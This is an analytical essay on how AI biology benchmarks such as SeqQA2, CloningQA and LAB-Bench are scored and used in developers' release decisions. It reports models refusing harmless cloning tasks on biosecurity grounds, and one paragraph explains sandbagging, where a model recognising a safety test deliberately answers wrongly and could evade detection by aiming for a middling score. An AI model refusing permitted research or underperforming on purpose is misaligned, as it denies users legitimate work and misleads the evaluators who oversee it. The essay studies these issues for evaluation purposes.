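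The trained model had learned to use one set of tools on 15 kinds of question. It did better on the questions it had trained on than on new ones of the same kinds, and nothing in the result suggests that it had become a competent biologist. An 89% score from a general-purpose model without special training is better evidence of wider competence, but the score still covers only a narrow range of tasks, most of which laboratories already do with software.

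Literature search doesn't suit these questions well, because it can supply facts about an enzyme but can't count the letters between two cuts. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a study of literature search for models, includes both question sets and adds retrieved passages to the prompt. The search had to leave out the DNA sequences, because a long string of letters is only noise in a keyword index.

### SeqQA2 and the narrowing gap between models

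The LABBench2 team rebuilt the set as SeqQA2, which has 400 questions. A biologist on the team wrote a template for each of 20 kinds of task, and the team filled each template with 20 different sequences or sets of data. The questions have no answer options, and many tasks, such as designing primers, have more than one right answer, so a program tests the model's answer. For a primer task, it can simulate the PCR with the model's primers and check the product.

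Testers can paste the sequence into the question, supply it as a file or make the model find it. Finding it is by far the hardest for models. In a June 2026 rerun of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 11.5% when it had to supply the sequences itself without any tools. Models did very poorly on this version even with web search. In practice, a user could often avoid this problem by downloading the sequence and attaching the file.

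When models did have the sequence, tools raised scores substantially and acted as what Laurent and colleagues call a "great equalizer" between models. A later experiment shows the size of the effect. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model divide up the work of planning, searching databases, and writing and running code. The team tested four models on SeqQA2, alone and inside this system:

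| Model | Alone | Inside Bioinfoysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.75% | 75.00% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.50% | 66.00% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.75% | 69.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.61% | 68.50% |

The gap between the best and worst models was 33 points when they worked alone and 9 points when they worked inside the system. Inside the system, all three weaker models scored higher than GPT-5.5 did alone. The exact figures deserve some caution because the developers tested their own system and the report's abstract gives lower averages than its results table, but the gap narrowed too much for these problems to explain it.

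If a developer tests two models without tools and one scores far higher on sequence work, the gap may be a poor measure of what users could do with either, because anyone can connect the weaker model to free software. Restricting access to the stronger model would then prevent less misuse than one would expect from the scores.

No model reached 80%, even inside the system. Some answers failed because of units, rounding or sequence format, and the DeepAutonomy Team's own review found biologically valid designs that the checking program had rejected. The team has an interest in finding such cases, but a program can only check the conditions its author thought to include. The checking program may therefore keep the highest achievable score below 100%, as the answer key may for open-ended ProtocolQA.

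### What an average hides

Two models with the same average score on SeqQA2 can differ in which projects they can complete. Suppose both score 60%, but one gets every question right in 12 of the 20 kinds of task and every question wrong in the other eight, while the other gets 60% right in each kind. If primer design is among the first model's eight failures, it will fail at any project that needs new primers. The second model could often get through the same project with a few repeated attempts.

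Laurent and colleagues found that all the models did worst when they had to pick out or change a particular stretch within a long sequence, as in designing primers or identifying an amino acid. The models did better on tasks that treat a sequence as a whole, such as judging its complexity or scoring how well two sequences line up. Tools made an especially large difference on tasks that mostly need calculation, such as working out the share of G and C.

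The Bioinfoysis results suggest that some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. Primer design, one of the worst areas for the models that Laurent and colleagues tested, was among the areas that improved most inside the system. The hardest tasks still included answering questions about amino acids in a protein-coding stretch, designing primers for Gibson assembly (a method that joins pieces of DNA through matching ends), and changing a gene's letters without changing its protein. These tasks involve several dependent steps, and a correct calculation at one step doesn't help if the model has already chosen the wrong stretch.

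A model's weakest skill among those a project needs is often more informative about risk than its average score. It isn't decisive, because a person may be able to do the step that requires that skill another way, for instance with a free primer-design program. But a tester who sees only the average can't tell which skill is weakest. Rodriques and his colleagues at FutureHouse originally reported SeqQA results by type of question, whereas the Inspect Evals version gives a single average.

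Model rankings can also depend on how scores are averaged across test conditions. An earlier version of Laurent and colleagues' public leaderboard ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on SeqQA2, with 52.5%. A later version ranked models by mean score and put Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 44.2%. Both versions list 33 runs of seven models, so the change seems to come from the averaging method rather than new evidence about either model.

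### Writing the whole plan

Cloning Scenarios tests whether a model can predict the result of a cloning plan. In CloningQA, its successor in LABBench2, the model is given a goal and has to write the plan itself, including the pieces of DNA, the enzymes and every step. It writes the plan in a simple formal language, and a program simulates it from beginning to end. CloningQA has only 14 tasks, so each is worth about seven percentage points.

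With tools, GPT-5.2 completed 4 of the 14 tasks, or 28.6%. It declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds, even though the benchmark is about helping ordinary research, and got about half of the tasks it attempted right. Harmless questions are supposed to avoid refusals, but here a safeguard made the model look considerably less able than it was. A version without the safeguard might well score higher, so testers who want to measure ability need to count refusals separately from failures.

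With tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better when the DNA sequences came in files than when they were in the question. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sequences, many of which have 3,000 base pairs or more. A model can pass a file straight to a program, but it has to copy a sequence from the question letter by letter before any program can use it.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, October 2026) is larger and stricter, with 65 tasks. Fifty of them, drawn from scientists' laboratory notebooks, specify a plasmid, and the model must plan how to make it from a given stock of materials. A simulator runs the plan, which passes only if it yields a single product with exactly the right sequence. The other 15 tasks, most of them based on published studies, start from a scientific question, and the model must choose which pieces of DNA to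 use to answer it.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight systems, at 30.6%, and the others scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. Sivakumar and colleagues again give no human score. All eight systems had Python and packages for handling sequences and designing primers, yet the best scored more than three times as high as the worst. Tools seem to reduce differences between models much more when the task is mainly calculation than when the model has to decide what to calculate.

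The failed plans support this. In the 50 planning tasks, GPT-6 Astra made 365 unsuccessful attempts, and only five failed because the product had the wrong sequence. Primers were the first obstacle in 246, and another 92 ended in a mixture or some other result that wasn't a single product. The simulator stops at the first fatal error, so these counts exclude later ones. In many of the primer failures across the eight systems, each primer matched its target but the two could not work together in one reaction. The models mostly knew what they were trying to make but overlooked some practical condition that a molecular biologist would routinely check.

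Refusals also affected scores on this benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon refused in 104 of its 500 attempts at the planning tasks and passed 15.2% overall. Leaving out the refusals would raise its pass rate to about 19%, level with Claude Opus 5.5.

GPT-6 Astra passed 27.0% of single attempts at the planning tasks, but over ten attempts it solved 72% of the tasks at least once, at a cost of about $21 per task. As with BenchBench-Protocol, the higher figure applies in practice only if someone can pick out the good answer. The simulator does this in the benchmark, but a user would need experience or software that checks the same practical conditions. Sivakumar and colleagues observe that failed plans usually read as complete and well reasoned, and a mistake in a cloning plan may surface only after days or weeks of work.

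### The work these questions leave out

All of these tests end with an answer or a plan on a computer, so a solver could get a perfect score without being able to obtain DNA, enzymes or cells, measure out a millionth of a litre of liquid, keep a sample cold, or grow bacteria without contaminating them. The solver also wouldn't need to be able to notice that a tube looks wrong, or decide whether a faint, smeared band on a gel is good enough to continue.

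The simulated plans also give the same result every time. Real enzymes lose activity and cells grow badly for no obvious reason, and Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can't capture all such variation. Laurent and colleagues likewise say that LABBench2 simplifies or omits hands-on work, unclear goals and repeated attempts over days or weeks. A scientist using a model would also go back and forth with it, while BenchBench-Cloning allows only one request and one submission, so the model can't check which materials the lab has.

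A test can include some of this if people carry out the model's suggestions. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, in which GPT-5 tried to make a harmless cloning procedure more efficient over several rounds of real experiments. The model had to respond to the results of each round, which no question set requires. But trained people did the lab work, so the project provides little evidence about whether a beginner could have done it.

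## How a score is calculated and what the expert baseline means

LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions let a solver decline to answer. Narayanan and colleagues reproduce a SeqQA question with four sequences as options and a fifth option, "Insufficient information to answer this question". Choosing the fifth option never earns credit, but it lets testers distinguish declining from guessing. The meaning of a score therefore depends partly on how testers count declined questions. It also depends on luck and on which people they compare the model with.

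### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Inspect Evals reports three measures for the question sets that Rodriques announced:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions on which the model picked something other than "Insufficient information".
- Coverage is the share of questions on which the model picked something other than "Insufficient information".

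Accuracy is therefore precision multiplied by coverage. Two models can have the same accuracy and very different precision, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | Answered | Correct | Accuracy | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Model B | 75 | 60 | 60% | 80% | 75% |

Model A gives 40 wrong answers and Model B gives 15. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would be better off with Model B, because a wrong answer about a cloning step can waste a week, while someone told "I don't know" only has to look elsewhere. Precision therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets when the concern is what a beginner could do with a model.

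Precision is also easy to inflate. On a 100-question test, a model that attempts only the ten easiest questions and gets nine right has a precision of 90% and an accuracy of 9%. Rodriques saw a milder form of this on Cloning Scenarios, where some models got above-chance precision by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones, without being able to work out any of the answers. When LAB-Bench came out, the only model score that beat the human experts was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision on the questions about tables.

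If only accuracy counts, a model loses nothing by guessing. When Narayanan and colleagues trained models on questions about the scientific literature, they discouraged guessing by giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0.1 for admitting uncertainty. With those rewards, answering earns more on average than admitting uncertainty only if the model has a better than 55% chance of being right.

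### The guessing floor

A solver who picks at random among five options gets 20% right on average. A solver who notices that "Insufficient information" is never scored as correct can guess among the other four and average 25%. Scores between about 20% and 25% are therefore no evidence of skill.

A model can also score below the floor if it often declines to answer or gives answers that the grading software can't read. Qwen3-8B, the small model that *BioAlchemy* started from, scored 8.4% on SeqQA and 5.8% on Cloning Scenarios, both lower than random guessing would score. After training on about 150,000 questions drawn from biology papers, it scored 22.3% and 15.2%. The new SeqQA score only matches random guessing, and the new Cloning Scenarios score is still below it. The model may simply have started answering more often, or become better at writing answers in the required form, which the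 training slightly rewarded. Coverage figures would help to separate these explanations from real learning, but the reported results are average accuracies.

The same training raised the model's ProtocolQA score from 42.7% to 46.2%. That gain is better evidence of learning because both scores are far above the floor, but it is only about four more correct answers out of 108.

### How much of a score is luck

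The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions that its writers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers drew many samples of questions and calculated this range each time, about 95% of the ranges should contain the model's true accuracy. For a score of 60% on the 33 public Cloning Scenarios questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or 8.5 percentage points, so the margin is about 17 points either way.

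| Question set | Questions | Example score | Value of one answer | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 60% | 3.0 points | ±17 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 79% | 0.9 points | ±8 points |
| SeqQA | 600 | 79% | 0.2 points | ±3 points |

Scores on a small test are coarse. On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview answered 13 of 33 questions correctly, or 39.4%. One fewer correct answer would have given 36.4%, and one more 42.4%. The full set has 41 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 41 rounds to 39.4%, so OpenAI evidently used only the 33 public questions. OpenAI reported the same score for four of the five models it compared. This is less surprising than it would be on SeqQA, because only 34 scores are possible on this set and related models tend to get the same questions right.

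Someone guessing among five options would get 13 or more of the 33 questions right about once in 120 attempts, or about once in 20 if there were four options. So o1-preview was probably doing better than guessing, but 33 questions are too few to be sure.

The scores also don't firmly establish that the model did worse than the experts. The experts' 60% lies just outside the model's margin of error, which runs from about 23% to 56%, but the experts' score is uncertain too. If it rests on one answer to each of the 41 questions, its margin is about 15 points, and the margin on the gap between the two scores is about 22 points, slightly more than the 21-point gap itself.

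The standard formula also somewhat understates the uncertainty in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets everything right, because the margin is then zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and never has zero width. For 13 out of 33 it gives a range of 25% to 56%, close to the standard one. For 33 out of 33 it gives 90% to 100%, so even a perfect score on Cloning Scenarios would be consistent with a model that fails one such question in ten.

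The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but in SeqQA, the largest of the three sets, a model that can do one question can usually do most of the other 39 of the same kind. If a model gets all the questions right in 12 of the 15 kinds and none in the other three, it scores 80%, and the formula gives a margin of 3 points. That margin is wide enough, or even wider than necessary, for measuring ability on these 15 tasks alone. But as evidence about sequence work in general, the 600 answers amount to about 15 independent observations, and the margin is closer to 20 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reports that standard errors that allow for related answers can be more than three times the ones testers usually publish. It also reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in a public ranking were not statistically significant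 when re-analysed with the software.

Testers can compare two models more precisely by looking at individual questions. Suppose two models take ProtocolQA and get the same result on 96 of the 108 questions. On the other 12, the first model is right nine times and the second three times, which gives the first a lead of 5.6 points. If both scores are near 50% and a tester treats them as separate samples, the margin of error on that lead is about 13 points. If the tester uses only the questions on which the models differ, the margin falls to about 6 points, and the lead still isn't quite statistically significant. For this comparison, testers need each model's result on every question, not just its published average.

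Running the same questions many times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. *BioAlchemy* reports a final Cloning Scenarios score of 15.2% with a margin of 4.6 points, which reflects only the variation among ten runs. The choice of 33 questions adds uncertainty of about 12 points. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins that cover both sources of uncertainty. Meta resampled both the questions and the repeated answers 1,000 times and based the margins on the spread of the results. Two developers' "ProtocolQA" scores may not come from the same questions, since Meta gives the benchmark's size as 82 questions and Inspect Evals gives it as 108.

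### Who the experts were

FutureHouse let its PhD-level experts use any ordinary software and gave them ample time. Narayanan and colleagues report that the experts earned an hourly rate plus bonuses for performance and for finishing. Without such incentives, a baseline would reflect the experts' patience as well as their knowledge. The experts' conditions were good by the standards of the field. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance.

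On Cloning Scenarios, the experts apparently gave up despite the bonuses, which is why Rodriques and Laurent and colleagues attach a caveat to the human score. Rodriques also suggested that for harder tasks a human baseline "may cease to be meaningful". That seems too pessimistic, since higher pay and fewer questions would probably fix much of the problem. But this would be expensive, and reanalysis can't correct the 2024 figure.

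The difference between accuracy and precision also affects the comparison with experts. If experts attempted 70 of 100 questions and got 60 right, their accuracy would be 60% and their precision 86%. A model that attempted all 100 and got 65 right would be above expert level by accuracy but far below it by precision. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether the experts skipped questions because they couldn't answer them or because they didn't want to make the effort.

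Even with a sound baseline, "above expert" can mean different things. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the pooled answers of OpenAI's 19 scientists scored well above the median scientist, so a model could beat a typical expert and still score below the group. The result also depends on whether experts answer questions in their own specialties. Meta's report includes the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Its expert score of 33% is the median for biologists who answered questions in their own areas. If they had answered questions from all areas, they would presumably have scored lower, and more models would have counted as superhuman. Meta also reports the human score with a margin of 0.0, which ignores the variation that would be expected between different groups of biologists.

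The experts and the model may also have worked under different conditions. Narayanan and colleagues call their own comparison with humans "fraught" because the people didn't have the model's tools. Their main result also compared a vote over hundreds of the model's attempts with people's ordinary answers. Sometimes the test itself differs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examines Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Adding published expert scores made the results much easier to interpret, since Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to select every correct statement, while Gemini only had to pick one answer.

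That change of format can alter how two models compare. On the easier version of the virology test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%, so the newer model appeared no better. When SecureBio gave them the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. An expert score from one version is almost useless for judging a model's score on the other.

A model can be helpful while scoring below the expert baseline. A beginner who would get 30% of troubleshooting questions right could gain a lot from a model that gets 50% right, even if experts get 79%. A score below the experts' is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires expert-level advice.

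### Putting different tests on one scale

Because experts find some tests much harder than others, a raw score of 70% might be poor on one test and outstanding on another. One way to put them on a common scale is to calculate

(model − expert) / (1 − expert)

The result is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for a model that equals the experts, and negative for a model that scores below them. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* uses this formula to show eight tests in a single chart.

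On ProtocolQA, where experts scored about 79%, o1-preview's 81% becomes (0.81 − 0.79) / 0.21, or about 0.10. On Cloning Scenarios, its 39.4% becomes (0.394 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about −0.5. A positive result means the model outscored the experts, and a negative one means it fell short, but the sizes are hard to compare across benchmarks. Blind guessing that scores 20% gives −1.0 on Cloning Scenarios and −2.8 on ProtocolQA, though the guesser knows equally little about both. The formula magnifies differences in accuracy more when the expert score is higher, including differences due to luck. One extra correct answer on ProtocolQA raises the result by more than 0.04.

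An error in the expert baseline also makes the score wrong. A model that answers 70% of Cloning Scenarios correctly gets a score of 0.25, well above expert level. If properly motivated experts would have answered 80% correctly, the model's score should be −0.5.

For models below expert level, a more sensible score is the model's margin over chance divided by the experts' margin over chance, or (model − chance) / (expert − chance). Random guessing then scores 0 on every test. With chance at 20%, o1-preview's score on Cloning Scenarios becomes 0.49.

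### What can push a score up

Contamination is the most familiar cause of inflated scores. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and would get 60% of the others right, it scores 68%. LAB-Bench's published files include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the questions from their training text. This works only if everyone who copies the questions also copies the string. Narayanan and colleagues found that websites had reposted LAB-Bench's literature-search questions, called LitQA2, without the string, so those questions may well be in the training data of later models.

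Another check is to compare a model's scores on the public questions and the ones FutureHouse held back, since a model that has seen the public questions should do much better on them. This check is weak for the smaller sets. Cloning Scenarios has only eight unpublished questions, so at scores around 60% the gap would have to be nearly 40 points before a tester could rule out luck. If FutureHouse held back a fifth of ProtocolQA, about 27 questions, the gap would have to be about 17 points at scores near 79%. SeqQA's held-back set is large enough to detect a gap of 7 or 8 points, but Narayanan and colleagues released 150 previously unpublished SeqQA questions with their paper. Others can now reproduce their result, but those questions are no longer a clean test for new models.

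A model can also learn the test without seeing any of its questions. Narayanan and colleagues trained a small model for SeqQA that practised on 500 public questions, and FutureHouse had generated the unpublished test questions by the same procedure. Copying successful solutions gave the model most of its improvement, further practice added 14 points, and voting over repeated attempts added about 20 more. During training, its solutions became shorter and less varied as it settled on a few routines that worked for these 15 kinds of question. A check for memorised questions would not have detected this.

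In *BioAlchemy*, by contrast, the training questions covered biology in general. A model of the same size trained on far more questions but gained only 14 points on SeqQA. The comparison is imperfect because Narayanan and colleagues also gave their model DNA software. Still, a jump in a new model's SeqQA score may come from training on similar exercises, in which case it is poor evidence of progress in the rest of biology.

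Errors in the answer key have less predictable effects. They are common even in well-known tests. In MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions on many subjects, only 43% of the virology questions are free of errors. A wrong key usually lowers the scores of good solvers, including the experts, which makes "above expert" easier to achieve. It also raises the score of a model that has memorised the key or makes the same mistake as the question writer. If the key is wrong for 10% of questions, a solver who is always right gets only about 90%, so a score of 97% would be a sign of contamination.

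### What can push a score down

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe has to worry more about scores that are too low, and refusals are one cause. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, refused no questions on ProtocolQA or SeqQA but refused a few on Meta's private tests, which concern harmless stand-ins for dangerous biological agents. The text of Meta's report gives a refusal rate of 3–4% on both a knowledge test and a protocol test, but its table lists 3.75% and 3.29% for two versions of the knowledge test and zero for the protocol test. Either way, the effect on the score is small. Leaving out the refusals would raise the model's score on the version with the 3.75% rate from 76.5% to about 79.5%, a change well within the margin of error. Refusals are a much bigger problem on longer tasks such as CloningQA, where GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the time.

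A model can lose marks for correct answers given in the wrong format. Llama 4 Maverick and CWM sometimes formatted their answers incorrectly, so Meta had another language model extract the intended option before grading. Without such a step, the score partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions. A limit on answer length can also lower scores, since a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it gives an option.

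The wording of the instructions also affects the score. Meta tried six versions of the general instructions that precede the questions, and CWM's ProtocolQA score ranged from 48.6% to 53.1%, a difference of about five of the 108 questions. The lowest score came from an elaborate request to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts, and the highest came from no instructions. Some of the difference is probably luck, so Meta's policy of reporting the best result biases the score slightly upward. For a safety test, an overestimate is the better error, because a determined user would also try several prompts.

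A model may score poorly because it lacks a skill, because a tester prompted it badly, or because its safeguards interfered, and these causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts and other settings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from spring 2025. None of the reports fully described how testers elicited the model's abilities. Developers may have deliberately left out details that could help attackers or competitors. In that case, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they show the details to an independent body, which can then publicly confirm that the testing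 was sound.

Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a safety test and has some reason to appear less capable could choose wrong answers to questions it can solve. If it did so on every question, it would score far below the guessing floor, which would suggest sandbagging, although Qwen3-8B's 5.8% shows that a very low score can have other causes. A model that aimed for 50% would be much harder to detect, because a deliberate error on a multiple-choice question looks the same as a genuine one.

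One possible check for hidden skills is to train the model briefly on similar questions and see whether its score jumps, on the theory that hidden skills come back faster than new ones develop. This check is poorly suited to SeqQA. In the experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, training on a few thousand worked solutions greatly raised the small model's score, and there is no reason to think the model had been hiding anything.

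## How developers have used the scores in release decisions

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Testing this directly would mean asking people to build a weapon, so developers use rule-out tests, in which a low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI used ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios this way in September 2024. Eight months later, an Anthropic model scored at or above expert level on both, and developers had to decide what to do with models they could no longer show to be harmless.

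### The rule-out argument

Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. A rule-out test works the same way and depends on two premises:

- Difficulty: the test is easier than the feared task, so any model that could help with the task would pass the test.
- Failure: the model clearly fails the test.

If a model fails a test of a skill that the feared task requires, it can't help with that task. Passing the test says little about whether the model can help, because the task can be much harder than the test.

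In practice both premises are only probable, and an example with invented numbers shows how much a result should count. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could give a beginner dangerous help. Suppose also that 95% of models that could give such help would pass the test, as would 40% of models that couldn't. The tester's estimate should then fall to about 3% if the model fails (0.3 × 0.05 divided by 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.6), but rise only to about 50% if it passes.

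If models get better at ordinary biology until 95% of the harmless ones pass as well, the estimate stays at 30% whether a model passes or fails. The same questions then no longer help to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Three tests of o1-preview

OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" for the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under OpenAI's voluntary policy at the time, a medium-risk model could meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat. A high-risk model could do the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology. OpenAI had committed not to release a high-risk model until safeguards brought the risk down, but had made no special commitment for medium-risk models.

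OpenAI rated o1-preview above the "low" it had given GPT-4o because trained experts planned better with the model than with a search engine. It argued against a high rating because making a biological weapon takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI was developing a laboratory test of this claim with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before finishing the test. In the meantime, it relied on three multiple-choice tests as early indicators.

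| Test | Easier than coaching a beginner? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably | No: 81%, against about 79% for experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Plausibly, but the questions are secret | Unclear: about 69%, with no expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios | No | More or less: 39.4%, against 60% for experts |

ProtocolQA fits the premise that the benchmark is easier than the real task fairly well. Picking the right fix from a short list is easier than guiding a beginner through an experiment, so a model that did very badly on ProtocolQA would probably coach beginners poorly. But o1-preview matched human experts. This was hard to see in OpenAI's chart, which showed a near-final version's score of 74.5% and had no line for human experts. The final model's score of 81% appeared only in the text.

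The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tacit-knowledge test, which covers details that published papers tend to leave out. OpenAI described the answers as obscure to anyone outside the field, but outsiders can't judge how hard the test is without seeing a question. It is just as hard to judge whether the models failed it. The near-final o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%, but OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. Hard multiple-choice tests also often contain disputed answers. On GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only about 74% of the questions have uncontroversially correct answers. If Gryphon's test had a similar share, 69% could already be close to the best that anyone could do.

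Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three benchmarks on which o1-preview fell well short of the experts. A model could fail this test and still be good at coaching a user, because the questions are laborious even for specialists with DNA software and some biological threats involve no cloning. OpenAI also had the model answer each question in one go, whereas a real user could break the problem into pieces or ask how to use the software.

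A person working with a model can score much higher than the model does alone. On an earlier set of long-form biology questions, OpenAI reported that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. The following month it reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0%. It may have changed the questions or the grading in between, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

None of the three tests meets both premises, and their strengths can't be combined, because poor results on a test harder than coaching don't make up for good results on an easier one. The medium rating for o1-preview may well have been right, but OpenAI hadn't shown that with these tests.

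OpenAI's later open-ended version of ProtocolQA was a sensible response, because o1-preview scored below the median scientist on it. But that version is closer to real troubleshooting, so it is less obvious that a model would have to pass it to be a useful coach. Any attempt to repair a rule-out test by making it harder has this problem, because the harder questions make failure less informative as well as more likely.

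### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold it missed

Anthropic gave LAB-Bench a more formal role. It sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). In 2025, ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) divides tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. They are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

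Anthropic's threshold required a model to perform at or above human level on each of four LAB-Bench sets: ProtocolQA, SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios and FigQA, which tests figure reading. Claude Opus 4 did so on the first three but was well below human level on FigQA, so it did not reach the threshold.

Requiring all four makes sense only if dangerous help depends on all four skills. It seems unlikely to depend on reading figures, since a beginner with a failed experiment could describe the result in words. Under this rule, a model could become perfect at protocols, sequences and cloning and still stay below the threshold because it reads figures poorly.

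The test conditions also made the threshold harder to reach. The rule applied to a "well-elicited" model, but Anthropic ran the questions without search or DNA software, which FutureHouse's experts had been free to use. US AISI had already found that such software raised SeqQA scores significantly. In a rule-out test, underestimating a model's ability is the dangerous error because it makes a capable model look incapable.

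In the event, the LAB-Bench result seems to have carried little weight. It was one of ten biology tests, and the others pointed in different directions:

- Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who spent three days trying to get harmful help from the model, reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many attempts.
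- On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ability and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, the model did better than experts on 17, far short of the threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor.
- In a planning trial with people, the model's effect came close enough to Anthropic's limit that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

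Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action" and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2. The LAB-Bench result alone favoured ASL-2 for both models. Anthropic was right not to treat it as decisive, though this leaves the threshold's purpose in question.

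OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It chose to treat ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards for that rating (*ChatGPT agent System Card*, July 2025).

### How quickly the scores rose

The scores that developers published over 14 months show how little room was left on the multiple-choice questions.

| Reported | Model | ProtocolQA | SeqQA | Cloning Scenarios |
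|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 57% | – | – |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 81% | – | 39.4% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Human level or above | Human level or above | Human level or above |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.7% | 85.2% | 75.8% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's scores correspond to 98 correct answers on the 108 public ProtocolQA questions, 511 of 600 on SeqQA and 25 of 33 on Cloning Scenarios. It answered 12 more Cloning Scenarios questions correctly than o1-preview, too large a difference to attribute to chance even on such a small test. But Anthropic put ten worked examples before each question and let the model reason at length, so some of the gain may come from the set-up.

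Without any software, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly matched the 87% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached on SeqQA with DNA software in 2024, which makes the newer score look less impressive. Users with the free programs installed could already get correct answers to most sequence questions of this kind a year before the developer's own tests showed it.

Claude Opus 4.5 again missed the LAB-Bench threshold only because of FigQA, where it scored 69.2% even with a tool for zooming in on parts of an image. The result no longer made a practical difference, because Anthropic was applying ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

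People use "saturated" to mean either that models have reached expert level or that their scores have little room to improve. Anthropic called a virology test saturated because its models had outscored human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was only 43.8%. Their definition suits tests used to compare models, but Anthropic's makes more sense for ruling out danger, because a model that matches the experts hasn't clearly failed, whatever its score. Within two months of its publication, multiple-choice ProtocolQA was useless by that standard for ruling out danger from OpenAI's best model.

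Developers kept using such tests anyway. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted how many of the biology tests in each developer's latest report were automatically graded benchmarks.

| Report | Biology tests | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Ho and Berg counted Anthropic's four LAB-Bench sets as one test. Counting them separately would raise the benchmark share of Anthropic's tests to 7 of 13, or 54%. The totals are more informative than the percentages, since Anthropic had six tests that were not benchmarks and Google DeepMind had one. Google DeepMind's five tests, two internal and three external, consisted largely of multiple-choice questions.

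Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether any score would have changed the release decision. Anthropic's rule for LAB-Bench was odd, but outsiders could see what result would have counted as a warning.

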